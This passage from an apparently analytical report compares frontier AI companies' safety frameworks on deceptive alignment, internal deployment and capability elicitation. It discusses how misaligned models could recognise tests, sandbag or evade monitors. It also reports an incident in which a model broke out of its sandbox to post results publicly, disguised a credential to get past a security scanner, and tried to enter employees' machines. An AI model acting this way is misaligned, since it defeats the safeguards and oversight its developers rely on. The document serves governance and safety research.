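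A written argument can include evidence that the designers of a fixed test did not anticipate, which helps when a danger is this poorly understood, but relying on someone's judgment of the argument is a weakness. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. The company must get outside review only if a report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and has significant redactions, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review.

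### xAI's pass mark

xAI is the only one of the five with a number. Its criterion for deploying a model, as METR quotes it, is "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a benchmark that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. If the model contradicts under pressure what it otherwise appears to believe, it has lied.

An outsider with access to the model could check this criterion, whereas no one can check "cannot rule out" or "a strong argument". But the threshold is very lenient, since a model that lied in 499 of 1,000 pressured answers would pass. This limit is ten times the 1 in 20 that xAI allows for answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions. The two rates measure different things, and a lie on a benchmark is usually less harmful than a usable weapons protocol. Even so, xAI gives the MASK figure as its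 threshold for loss of control, one of its two major categories of risk.

The company says it may also test for sycophancy, or excessive flattery, and plans to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. Neither lying under pressure nor flattery is close to deceptive alignment. A model concealing its aims from its developers would have a strong incentive to answer MASK honestly.

### Ability and propensity

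Google DeepMind's threshold concerns *ability*, or whether a model could deceive its overseers if it tried, while MASK measures *propensity*, or whether a model does deceive people in the test's circumstances. OpenAI's two categories closest to deceptive alignment and Anthropic's written argument cover both ability and propensity.

Stelling and colleagues distinguish three arguments developers can make that a model is safe. The model may lack the dangerous ability, the safeguards may prevent harm even if the model has it, or the model may be unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Tests of ability support the first argument, and tests of propensity support the third. The second depends on how well the safeguards work against a model trying to defeat them.

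Evidence that a model cannot get around basic oversight is more reassuring than evidence that it is not inclined to, because a model without that ability is fairly safe whatever its aims. But models become more capable, and once a developer can no longer show that its model is incapable of deception, it has to rely on safeguards or on evidence about propensity, which becomes less reliable at the same point.

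A made-up calculation shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that a well-behaved model passes an honesty test 95% of the time. If a misaligned model cannot recognise the test, it might pass only 20% of the time. A pass then cuts the probability of misalignment to

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023

or about 2%. If the misaligned model can recognise the test and behaves accordingly, it also passes 95% of the time, and the probability stays at exactly 10%. The developer has learned nothing from the pass. To interpret an honesty score, then, one first has to know how good the model is at recognising tests, which is part of what Google DeepMind's threshold covers and which xAI's criterion leaves out.

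Capability tests have a similar flaw, because a model might deliberately underperform. They are still somewhat safer to rely on, since testers can tell the model to deceive as well as it can, and can treat a suspiciously poor result as a warning.

The companies also differ on how they treat unclear evidence. A Google DeepMind model reaches the level if the company "cannot rule out" the danger, and Anthropic's threshold similarly requires only a plausible risk. On MASK, 49% passes and 50% fails, regardless of any doubt about what the score means. Anthropic's threshold also depends on where people use the model, so the same weights could cross it inside an AI company but not in a shop's customer service.

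### One model, opposite decisions

A hypothetical model has just finished training. On the MASK benchmark, it lies in 30% of the answers it gives under pressure. It often succeeds when testers instruct it to complete a hidden task while a basic monitor is running, and it can often tell what kind of setting it is in. Nobody has seen it hide anything without an instruction to do so.

| Framework | What matters about this model | Result |
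|---|---|---|
| xAI | A 30% rate is below the 50% limit | It may deploy the model, as far as this criterion goes |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | It can get round basic oversight | No release until the company judges the remaining risk acceptable |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Its abilities fall in the research categories | No threshold to cross; the decision depends on the tracked categories |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Its capacity for subterfuge, and the access and reliance it will have | If it crosses the threshold, the company reports the risk and its executives decide |

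xAI could release this model and Google DeepMind could refuse to. Google DeepMind would have two ways to approve it. It could show that its safeguards are strong enough, which is doubtful if the monitor keeps missing the hidden tasks. Or it could conclude that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities, and a reviewer looking for evidence of that would find a model that lies in three pressured answers out of ten. The same 30% is a pass at one company and a reason for concern at the other.

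Google DeepMind's reviewers might still approve the release if they decide that lying when a user pushes for it reveals little about whether the model would undermine human control. Under version 3.0, they would not have needed to decide this, because the level had no consequences.

The decisions could reverse for a different model. If a model lied 60% of the time but were too limited to evade any monitor, xAI would have to hold it back, while Google DeepMind would not object under its stealth threshold.

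### Three zones in Shanghai

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute that did not sign the Seoul commitments, has gone further than most of the twelve companies in testing for deception. It developed a risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI and applied it in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The researchers sort models into three zones. Green models are suitable for routine deployment, yellow models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red models require suspending development, deployment or both.

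The researchers assess seven risks, including "strategic deception and scheming". They test for this risk by measuring dishonesty under pressure and by looking for sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose to avoid closer supervision. They give a definition that closely matches deceptive alignment under a different heading, "uncontrolled AI R&D", where they describe models that appear aligned during development while secretly optimising for another objective.

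The evaluations covered 18 models, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On deception and scheming, most models were rated green and some reasoning models yellow. None crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled AI R&D, and none was rated red in any risk area. The results date from July 2025, so they do not cover current models.

The laboratory, like xAI, uses behaviour in tests to decide on deployment. However, it has an intermediate zone and applies one set of tests to many developers' models, which makes their results comparable. The same objection applies to both approaches, because a model good enough at recognising tests would pass them, and the laboratory would rate it green.

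This institution made no promise in Seoul and still wrote about deception, though it is only one case for judging the influence of templates. The researchers cite Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR in their opening paragraph, which fits the idea that concepts of misalignment spread among the researchers who worry about it, whether or not officials ask for them.

### Missing guidance or immature science

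One explanation for this variety is that officials left companies to decide how to treat misalignment. If officials had added one line to the Seoul text asking each company to explain how it would detect and handle a misaligned model, any omission would have been visible. OpenAI's governance document supports this explanation. OpenAI wrote it to meet regulatory obligations, after the EU had named loss of control as a risk that developers must assess, and included loss of control among its risk tiers.

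The rival explanation for the templates' silence is that nobody knew what to ask for. Google DeepMind described its approach as nascent, and OpenAI wrote that some of its research categories were not ready for rigorous measurement. Stelling and colleagues, who have no product to defend, call the twelve companies' safeguards against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" and found that companies mostly describe open research problems. They also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. If officials had demanded a numerical limit in 2024, each company might have set a pass mark like xAI's.

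Immature science is a good explanation for the differences among the five companies that cover misalignment. One based its approach on an ability, another on a list of research topics, a third on an argument and a fourth on a pass mark, while Naver did little more than mention the subject. No official could have told them in 2024 which approach was right. Immature science is a much poorer explanation for why the other seven companies don't cover misalignment. A company that cannot measure a danger can still acknowledge it and say what it will do in the meantime, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI did. Nine companies have biological thresholds, even though these are also hard to test.

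Google DeepMind's revision also suggests that the science was not the only obstacle. In September 2025 the company called its definition of a dangerously stealthy model illustrative and attached no obligations to it. By April 2026 it had made release depend on a nearly identical definition. Its researchers may have become better at measuring stealth in those seven months, but the definition was already good enough to use.

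Missing guidance cannot fully explain the seven omissions either, because Microsoft, Amazon and Meta left misalignment out despite the UK's request. Companies probably did not need officials to tell them about dangers they already agreed on, such as biological weapons. They disagreed about misalignment, and a request they could ignore was probably too weak to persuade the doubters to include it.

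## How frameworks treat models used inside the company

A misaligned model can do harm before customers can use it, because the developer's staff usually use it first. They may also give it access that no customer would get, such as to the company's code or training systems. UK officials mentioned internal use in 2023 but made no specific request about it, and the Seoul text did not mention it.

Models used inside a company pose dangers besides theft. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents the results of a two-day workshop in 2025, where 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking discussed AI agents that do most of a company's research. An agent with aims of its own might falsify a safety experiment, plant bugs in code, or divert computing power from experiments to work nobody requested, such as research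 on evading the company's monitors. Outsiders were unlikely to notice, because when the paper appeared, the British and American government institutes assessed models only before external deployment and had no mechanism for tracking those used internally.

### Five questions about internal use

A developer that wants its framework to cover internal use has to decide when to assess a model, since tests done just before a public launch may come months after staff started using it. It also has to decide whether its thresholds apply during that earlier period and which safeguards they trigger, because screening customers does nothing about an agent that misbehaves on the company's own network. Someone has to approve internal use, and that person often has an interest in saying yes because the model speeds up the company's work. The developer also has to decide whom to tell outside the company,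 since the public can't see internal use unless the developer reports it.

The table shows the three leading developers' answers. Unless a cell lists another version, they come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it assess? | In a Risk Report every three to six months | Before deployment, including "significant agents deployed only internally" | Before high-risk internal use of a model at the stealth level, and periodically afterwards |
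| Do thresholds apply before internal use? | The sabotage threshold covers internal systems, but crossing it does not block their use | Yes, but most safeguards at the High level are due only before external release | Yes, for high-risk use of a model at the stealth level |
| Which safeguards? | For sabotage, none fixed in advance | High: security controls, plus protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use in the cyber category. Critical: a halt until adequate safeguards exist | Enough to make the risk acceptable, unless the model is "very unlikely" to have dangerous propensities |
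| Who approves? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from a safety group | An "appropriate governance function" (version 3.0) |
| Who outside is told? | The public, through Risk Reports, and in some cases outside reviewers | The public, for "major deployments" | Barely addressed: Stelling and colleagues gave the company 10% for explaining the role of outsiders |

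OpenAI has the most explicit rule on scope, but its safeguards for internal use vary by risk category. It requires strong security controls at the High level in all three of its tracked categories. In biology, safeguards against misuse are required only before external deployment. AI self-improvement has no further requirement at that level, so OpenAI could give every researcher a model that works like a mid-career engineer once the security controls were in place. Only the cyber category requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI reasons that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy could get past sandboxes and monitors, which would weaken the company's ability to track every other risk.

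The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment during internal deployment. It expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the one for cyber, and noted in passing that no other category triggers these safeguards. OpenAI partly fills this gap elsewhere in the framework by listing a safeguards report on misalignment as a "potential response" for a model that is High in any category and can act autonomously over long periods.

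OpenAI's framework can also be read more strictly. It counts important internal agents among its "covered deployments", and its general rule requires covered systems at the High level to have sufficient safeguards before deployment. Taken literally, this rule would require safeguards for these agents in every category. The guidelines for each category are narrower, and the chief executive makes the final decision, so the company can choose the reading it prefers. The safety group cannot block a decision by withholding its advice, although the board can reverse it.

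### How far the twelve frameworks reach

None of the three leading developers sets out specific safeguards against every risk from internal use. OpenAI comes closest, requiring safeguards during development at the Critical level in all three of its tracked categories. Anthropic and Google DeepMind write about internal use mainly in connection with sabotage, stealth and research automation.

METR's inventory of the twelve frameworks has no entry for internal deployment, but two of its entries concern models before release. Eleven companies protect model weights, and eight have conditions for halting development, which could take effect while only staff have the model. Amazon, Cohere and xAI protect weights but have no conditions for halting development, so protection against theft is their clearest commitment covering unreleased models. Naver has neither weight protection nor conditions for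 halting development. Its halting condition applies to deployment, as do xAI's numerical limits, and most readers would take "deployment" in both cases to mean release.

At least three of the twelve frameworks, those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have provisions written specifically for internal use. If no others do, 27 of the 66 pairs of frameworks disagree, a share of 0.41. The share would be lower only if seven or more of the other nine frameworks also had such provisions.

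This range is above the average of 0.23 for prescribed elements, as predicted. But 0.41 is also the share for capability thresholds, a prescribed element, so this is only weak evidence that the templates influenced the frameworks. The range is also too wide to show whether companies differ more on internal deployment than on misalignment or research automation.

### A model that only staff use

Suppose a developer has built a coding agent that can attack a reasonably well-defended network from start to finish and evade a basic monitor, but is far from automating AI research. The developer has no plan to release it. Thirty engineers try it in a restricted environment for a month, and then the developer wants to give it to all its technical staff, with access to the main code and the training systems.

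Under OpenAI's framework, the agent would be rated High in the cyber category. If it were a substantial advance on earlier systems, the company would have to test it before the thirty engineers started, and would also have to put strong security controls in place. The trial is probably too small to require safeguards against misalignment, but the wider rollout would require them.

OpenAI would then have to show that it had dealt with every plausible known way a misaligned agent could cause severe harm. It could argue that the agent reliably follows instructions, that monitoring stops harmful actions in time, or that the agent lacks the access it would need. Access to the training systems would undermine the last argument. OpenAI does not define "large-scale", so an outsider cannot tell whether the requirement starts at 100 users or 1,000.

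Under Google DeepMind's framework, the agent's ability to evade a monitor could put it at the stealth level. The restricted trial might not count as high-risk use, but giving the agent access to training systems very likely would. The company would need to judge the risk acceptable before granting that access, as it must before a release.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so the agent's skill at attacking networks would not trigger anything. The rollout could still take the agent over the sabotage threshold by giving it more access and making staff rely on it more. Anthropic would then have to describe the risk in a Risk Report, possibly months later, but its executives could allow the rollout to continue.

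The result at OpenAI would be different if the agent's dangerous skill were in biology. Staff could use the agent once the security controls were in place, because OpenAI requires the safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. The security controls include strict limits on access, which offer some protection against a malicious employee.

### OpenAI's pause of internal deployment

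A developer may act more cautiously than its framework requires. OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) that it had removed its own staff's access to a model. The model could work autonomously for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

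In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post an experiment's results only to the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit results to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post there. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions, and the model disguised a credential to get past the scanner.

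The model described what it was doing about the scanner in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, which made the behaviour easier to detect than deceptive alignment would be. The episode is therefore evidence that monitoring can catch a model that breaks rules openly, but much weaker evidence that it can catch one that hides its intentions.

OpenAI paused internal deployment and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. A new monitor follows the whole sequence of actions, because a harmful sequence can consist of steps that each look harmless. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. This makes individual employees partly responsible for approval, although the framework assigns it to the safety group and the chief executive.

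To check the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It gave no catch rate, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same thing on each rerun. In one case the safeguards missed, the model explored other live machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some belonging to other employees. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since. Staff had been using the model again for several weeks by the time the public learned of the pause.

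### Whether the framework required the pause

OpenAI did not mention its Preparedness Framework in the disclosure, and no clause in the framework required the company to suspend internal use after such incidents. The closest clause is a promise to check any reasonable evidence that safeguards are failing and then reconsider whether they are sufficient, which OpenAI could have done while staff kept using the model. The framework also has a fast-track procedure for the safety group to handle urgent risks, but it does not prescribe the response.

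The threshold rules don't settle the matter either. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber capabilities in April, so the newer model may well have been High too, but the disclosure does not include a rating. Even at High, the safeguards against misalignment apply to large-scale internal use, and this use was limited. The Critical level would have required a halt to development, but OpenAI did not announce its first model at that level until September.

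The research category "Undermining Safeguards" provides a stronger case for an obligation. If a model is High in any tracked category and OpenAI discovers that it tends to undermine safeguards, the framework suggests requiring a safety argument that holds up despite that tendency. OpenAI would have struggled to make such an argument for a model that was escaping its sandbox. However, the framework offers this only as a potential response. The pause was consistent with the framework but appears to have been voluntary.

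A minor escape can show that containment has failed before a more dangerous model exploits the same weakness. That is a reason for a policy on severe harm to cover incidents like these, although one could argue that it need not cover an unwanted post on GitHub. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and these incidents were nowhere near that. Clymer and colleagues had already recommended an incident response plan that restricts agents' access after suspicious activity and shuts them down if necessary. Such a clause would have committed OpenAI in advance to the kind of step it took.

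By then OpenAI had a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for internal practices that go beyond the law, so the Preparedness Framework is the better standard for judging a voluntary pause. Legal duties may still have influenced the decision to pause.

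### New rules and outside assessors

OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in August 2026, while it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It then announced new practices in blog posts. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was working on a framework to codify this requirement.

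OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Neither rule is in version 2 of the framework, where monitoring is only one of several possible safeguards. The safety group's role is still loosely defined, since OpenAI writes that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the group.

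Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, Apollo will examine the claim that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use" and publish a report that covers internal deployment. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot demand a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable.

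The assessors' access is narrower than the "employee-like" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Access to staff matters because a company's own account of its incidents may be incomplete. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California alleged in a lawsuit that month that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

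### Little trace of the UK paper

Any separate effect of the UK paper's remarks on internal use should be easiest to find in frameworks written after the paper but before the Seoul text. Only two of the twelve developers published their first framework in that period, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Both had taken part in the UK's request for policies, so they had probably seen the paper.

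OpenAI (2023) credited releasing models in stages with improving its safety procedures. But that first version had only one sentence on alignment, and misalignment during internal deployment did not get prominent coverage until version 2, almost 18 months after the UK paper. Google DeepMind's first framework was mainly about misuse, and the company did not make high-risk internal use of a stealthy model depend on a risk judgement until April 2026. Neither history suggests that the UK paper had much immediate effect.

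Even if one of those early frameworks had clearly addressed internal use, it would have been hard to trace that to British officials. Before the UK paper appeared, Anthropic had warned of a model escaping during internal use, and the other companies could have taken the idea from Anthropic. OpenAI's explanation for its 2025 rewrite points to a different influence. The company wrote that its systems were becoming "increasingly agentic", and agents that act on their own make internal use riskier whether or not officials have mentioned it.

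## How frameworks treat capability elicitation

A framework's rules, including those about internal use, take effect only when the developer finds out what its model can do, which depends on how hard its testers try. British officials gave advice on this mainly for outside testers. In Seoul, companies promised to evaluate their models but did not promise any particular level of effort. Both templates are therefore silent on the developer's own elicitation.

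### How a dangerous model can pass a test

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 hacking tasks and will treat it as dangerous if it solves 60 (all numbers here are invented). For this model, 40 tasks are easy, 40 hard and 20 impossible. With a plain prompt, it has a 70% chance of solving each easy task and a 5% chance of solving each hard one, so it solves about 28 + 2 = 30. With tools for running and debugging code, the chances rise to 90% and 20%, and it solves about 36 + 8 = 44.

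Testers can also let it try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With tools, ten attempts turn a 20% chance at a hard task into 89%, and success at the easy tasks becomes almost certain.

| Tasks solved out of 100 | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 30 | 56 |
| With tools | 44 | 76 |

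The model is the same in all four cells, but only testers who combine tools with repeated attempts would see it cross the threshold. Testers who added just one of the two could honestly report that they had made an effort and that the model was safe. The model would have reached an early-warning level of 40 in three of the four cells.

The formula treats the attempts as independent, so it overstates the gain for a model that keeps making the same mistake. The right number of attempts also depends on the kind of danger, because ten attempts are realistic only if an attacker can tolerate nine failures. A hacker may learn within seconds whether an exploit has worked, but someone growing a pathogen could lose weeks of work and scarce materials with each failure.

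*Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations, lists adequate elicitation among them. Another is that any model capable of the dangerous activity can also do the test tasks. If the tasks leave out the route an attacker would take, a model could fail them all, even with the best tools, and still be dangerous.

### Three companies and six items

A full elicitation standard would settle six matters before testing starts. The table shows how the three leading developers handle each, based on the evaluation passages that METR quotes. "Scaffolding" is software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and act in steps.

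| Item | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (extra training before the test) | At least basic training in following instructions, using tools and not refusing | Depends on expected access, for example if the weights will be released | Unspecified "other augmentations" |
| A version without safeguards | Yes, without training that could obscure an ability | Yes, a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons | Not mentioned |
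| Tools and scaffolding | Considers what a realistic attacker would have | The best available | "Appropriate scaffolding" |
| Computing budget | Enough to extrapolate to realistic attackers, with no figure | The most capable system settings, with no figure | Not mentioned |
| Allowance for future improvement | A new assessment after six months of better techniques | Treats any single result as a lower bound, with no stated margin | Aims to cover systems that people will probably build with the model |
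| Checks for deliberate underperformance | Not mentioned | Only as a research category, "sandbagging" | Not mentioned |

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most clearly on fine-tuning. Anthropic assumed that someone might steal a model's weights and retrain it freely, so it promised to do some fine-tuning on every model it tested fully. OpenAI matches its elicitation effort to the access it expects people to have. If it plans to keep a model's weights secret, it can leave out training that a thief would do, but the test result then depends partly on OpenAI's security.

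Anthropic also took on the heaviest burden of proof, since it had to demonstrate that researchers with enough resources "cannot elicit sufficiently useful results". In the invented example, a score of 44 would not have met this standard unless Anthropic could explain why a realistic attacker could not make ten attempts. By contrast, OpenAI writes that its evaluations "are intended to approximate" what an attacker could extract, and Google DeepMind writes that it will "seek to" equip the model appropriately.

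OpenAI acknowledges that a one-time test result is only a lower bound on what a model might later be able to do. That is a reason to retest on a schedule, but Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 0% for evaluation frequency and Anthropic 100%.

A fixed allowance for improvement is hard to provide. Anthropic's first policy included a safety buffer meant to ensure that a model would still be below the threshold after a sixfold increase in scale. In its review of the first year, Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid "rushed elicitation".

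Anthropic, which had made some of the most specific promises about testing, has since replaced version 2.2. In version 3.4, it writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It now prefers to present its argument after testing.

Testing a model with the resources an outside attacker would have also works poorly in two other areas the government templates don't cover, because it could underestimate the danger. For AI research automation, the people who can get the most out of a model are the developer's own researchers, who have the company's best tools and most of its computing power. For misalignment, the model itself may control how much of its ability it uses.

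### A general promise and a specified method

METR counts seven of the twelve frameworks as including a commitment to full elicitation: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. The frameworks of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA have none. Of the 66 possible pairs of frameworks, 35 (7 × 5) therefore differ on this commitment, a disagreement share of 0.53. Misalignment has the same share, and reclassifying one company could raise the elicitation share to the 0.55 found for research automation, so the counts are too close to rank the three topics by disagreement.

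The prescribed elements averaged 0.23, so the prediction holds on this count, even though METR's list favours agreement. METR drew up its first list from three policies that all promised full elicitation, whereas the other silent areas did not have to be common to be included in the comparison.

The result is weaker without the three thinnest frameworks, those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. Seven of the remaining nine companies make the promise, so the share of company pairs that differ falls to 0.39. Among these nine, that is well above the share for capability thresholds, which is 0, but the same as for halting development, which the Seoul text prescribes.

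The seven promises also vary widely in detail. Amazon refers only to "maximal capability evaluations" that will find the "outer bounds" of a model's dangerous abilities. Microsoft mentions fine-tuning, optimised prompts, plugins and setups with several agents, and would scale its effort to the resources of the relevant attackers. The next table counts the companies that name particular methods in the passages METR quotes.

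| Provision | Companies | Count | Disagreement share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General promise | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon | 7 | 0.53 |
| Tools or scaffolding | The same, except Amazon | 6 | 0.55 |
| Fine-tuning | Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Microsoft | 4 | 0.48 |
| Getting past refusals | Anthropic, OpenAI, G42 | 3 | 0.41 |
| New assessment every six months to allow for better techniques | Anthropic, Microsoft | 2 | 0.30 |
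| A figure for computing power or number of attempts | None | 0 | 0 |

The shares fall towards the bottom because fewer companies specify the method, so the lower figures don't indicate a common standard. No company gives the numbers that decided the outcome in the invented example. Two developers could make the same promise and test the same model, one with a single attempt and the other with ten, and disagree about whether it crosses a threshold.

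### SaferAI's scores for elicitation

Stelling and colleagues scored how well each company justifies that its elicitation matches the efforts of potential attackers. Full marks would also require details such as how much computing power the company uses for fine-tuning. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, Google DeepMind, Meta and G42 50%, and Amazon 25%. The other five scored 0%, and METR leaves out the same five, so two separate readings agree on which companies have nothing on elicitation.

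These scores can be used to compare how much detail the frameworks give, as well as whether they cover a topic. The table shows the average gap between two companies' scores, taken over all 66 pairs, for elicitation and for each of six criteria that correspond roughly to prescribed elements.

| Criterion | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| How precisely deployment safeguards are defined | 15 |
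| Capability thresholds in words | 16 |
| Commitment to halt | 20 |
| How the company decides whether to proceed | 26 |
| How precisely security measures are defined | 34 |
| *Elicitation* | 40 |
| Frequency of evaluations | 43 |

Companies' scores on elicitation vary well above the average of 26 for the other six criteria, as predicted, but two things weaken this result. No company scored above 50% on the first three criteria, so those scores had less room to spread. Companies also differ more on how often they test than on elicitation, even though the Seoul text calls for assessments at particular stages. It doesn't call for a schedule, which suggests that companies diverge wherever officials left the details open, including within a prescribed element.

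Almost four-fifths of the total gap on elicitation comes from pairs of companies in which only one makes a promise about it. The seven companies that make the promise differ from one another by an average of 26 points, with OpenAI and Amazon at the extremes.

Companies score lower on a related criterion, how they account for improvements made to a model after its initial training. Anthropic and Microsoft score highest at 50%, followed by OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind at 25%. The other seven score 10% or less. Full marks could require a justified safety margin, perhaps based on how quickly such improvements have arrived in the past.

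### Where the promise could have come from

The promise to elicit a model's full capabilities predates both templates. When METR first compared policies, in August 2024, it found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all intended to do this. Anthropic still had its first policy, which preceded the UK paper, and the other two companies had published theirs before the Seoul summit.

Anthropic has since claimed that its policy encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so "within a few months". The order of events is consistent with this, although Google DeepMind took eight months. But both companies could also have learned that better prompts raise test scores from their own engineers, who see this every day.

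Another possible source is METR, which originated the idea of these safety frameworks. It warns that evaluations without dedicated elicitation may significantly underestimate a model's capabilities. It recommends no single method but explains what each technique is for. For example, training a model not to refuse reduces the chance that refusals will hide an ability, and training it on the task helps anticipate what could happen if someone stole the weights.

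The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, later published the most detailed industry guidance in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The report covers all six items in some form. It says developers should keep "low-refusal" versions for testing, possibly with extra training in the dangerous skill, and work with the staff who know best how to get results from the model. They should also estimate how much attackers would invest, allow for better techniques or give each result an expiry date, and check whether a low score reflects a refusal or deliberate underperformance.

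The Frontier Model Forum also advises testers to separate faults that anyone could fix, such as a poor prompt, from real limits on what a model can do. It points out that testers usually examine one model at a time, whereas an attacker could use one model for ideas and another to carry them out, a problem that none of the six items solves.

The Forum's report appeared on 22 April 2025 and cites six existing company frameworks, so it cannot have inspired the first commitments to elicitation. It describes itself as a snapshot of developers' practices. The term "maximal capability evaluations" appears both in the report and in Amazon's earlier framework, so Amazon and the Forum may have drawn on the same discussions. The guidance also did not reach every developer. xAI revised its framework four months later, and METR still found no commitment to elicitation in it.

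A shared report is also weak evidence that developers share a policy. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, published in February 2026, describes an "emerging industry consensus" on cyber thresholds and how to evaluate them. Anthropic dropped cyber operations from its policy that same month.

The six frameworks that the Forum's 2025 report cites belong to the six companies that answered the UK government's request in 2023. All six promise full elicitation. Of the other six companies, only G42 makes that promise, and SaferAI helped write its framework. The UK paper may not explain this split, because the companies split in much the same way on research automation, where officials gave no advice. The six are also mostly large developers with experienced testers, who would know about elicitation without the paper.

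If the UK paper affected what companies wrote about method, it could have made them say less, because officials warned against publishing elicitation techniques. That warning is a good reason to withhold a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, but a weak one for withholding the number of attempts or the amount of computing power, which would help an attacker very little.

### Whether the details belong in system cards

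A company could reply that a framework is the wrong place for such details, because a method fixed in 2025 might be obsolete a year later. The system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model, can instead describe exactly what testers did.

In practice, model reports have left out many details of how capabilities were tested. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a set of criteria for reporting such tests. None of the three fully described the elicitation procedure or specified what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Their omissions also differed. On a virology test that all three used, only Google's report gave labelled confidence intervals, but it lacked the human expert scores that the other two included for comparison.

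Those three models date from 2025, and newer model cards may give more detail. But readers of these reports could not tell whether a reassuring score was more like the 44 or the 76 in the invented example.

Stelling and colleagues left cards out of their scoring partly because a card may record only what a company did once, while a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing it. They also found that cards vary in depth, even between models from the same company. Some models are released without a card. xAI released Grok 4 without one, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

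A framework could avoid locking in methods that become obsolete by specifying what the company must disclose instead of how it must test. It could promise that every model card will state the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and any fine-tuning, and explain why a likely attacker could not do better. None of the elicitation passages that METR quotes contains such a promise. In 2024, Anthropic found that some of its own tests lacked basic prompting techniques, and outsiders learned of this only because the company chose to report it. Disclosing these details would take little effort and would let outsiders spot such gaps themselves.

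## Checking what changed once governments wrote rules on these matters

The EU's code of practice, finished in July 2025, and two later American state laws cover matters that the UK paper and the Seoul text left out, so researchers can compare each company's policy before and after officials addressed a topic. For example, developers that sign the code promise to tell a regulator how they elicited a model's abilities in each relevant test.

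This is a stronger test than comparing companies or topics at a single moment. Meta and Anthropic differ in staff, products and outlook, and misalignment and biological weapons differ in many ways besides the attention officials gave them. Comparing what one company wrote about one topic at different times removes most of those differences.

Other things also change over time, including what models can do. A rough correction is to subtract the change in areas that the new rule does not cover:

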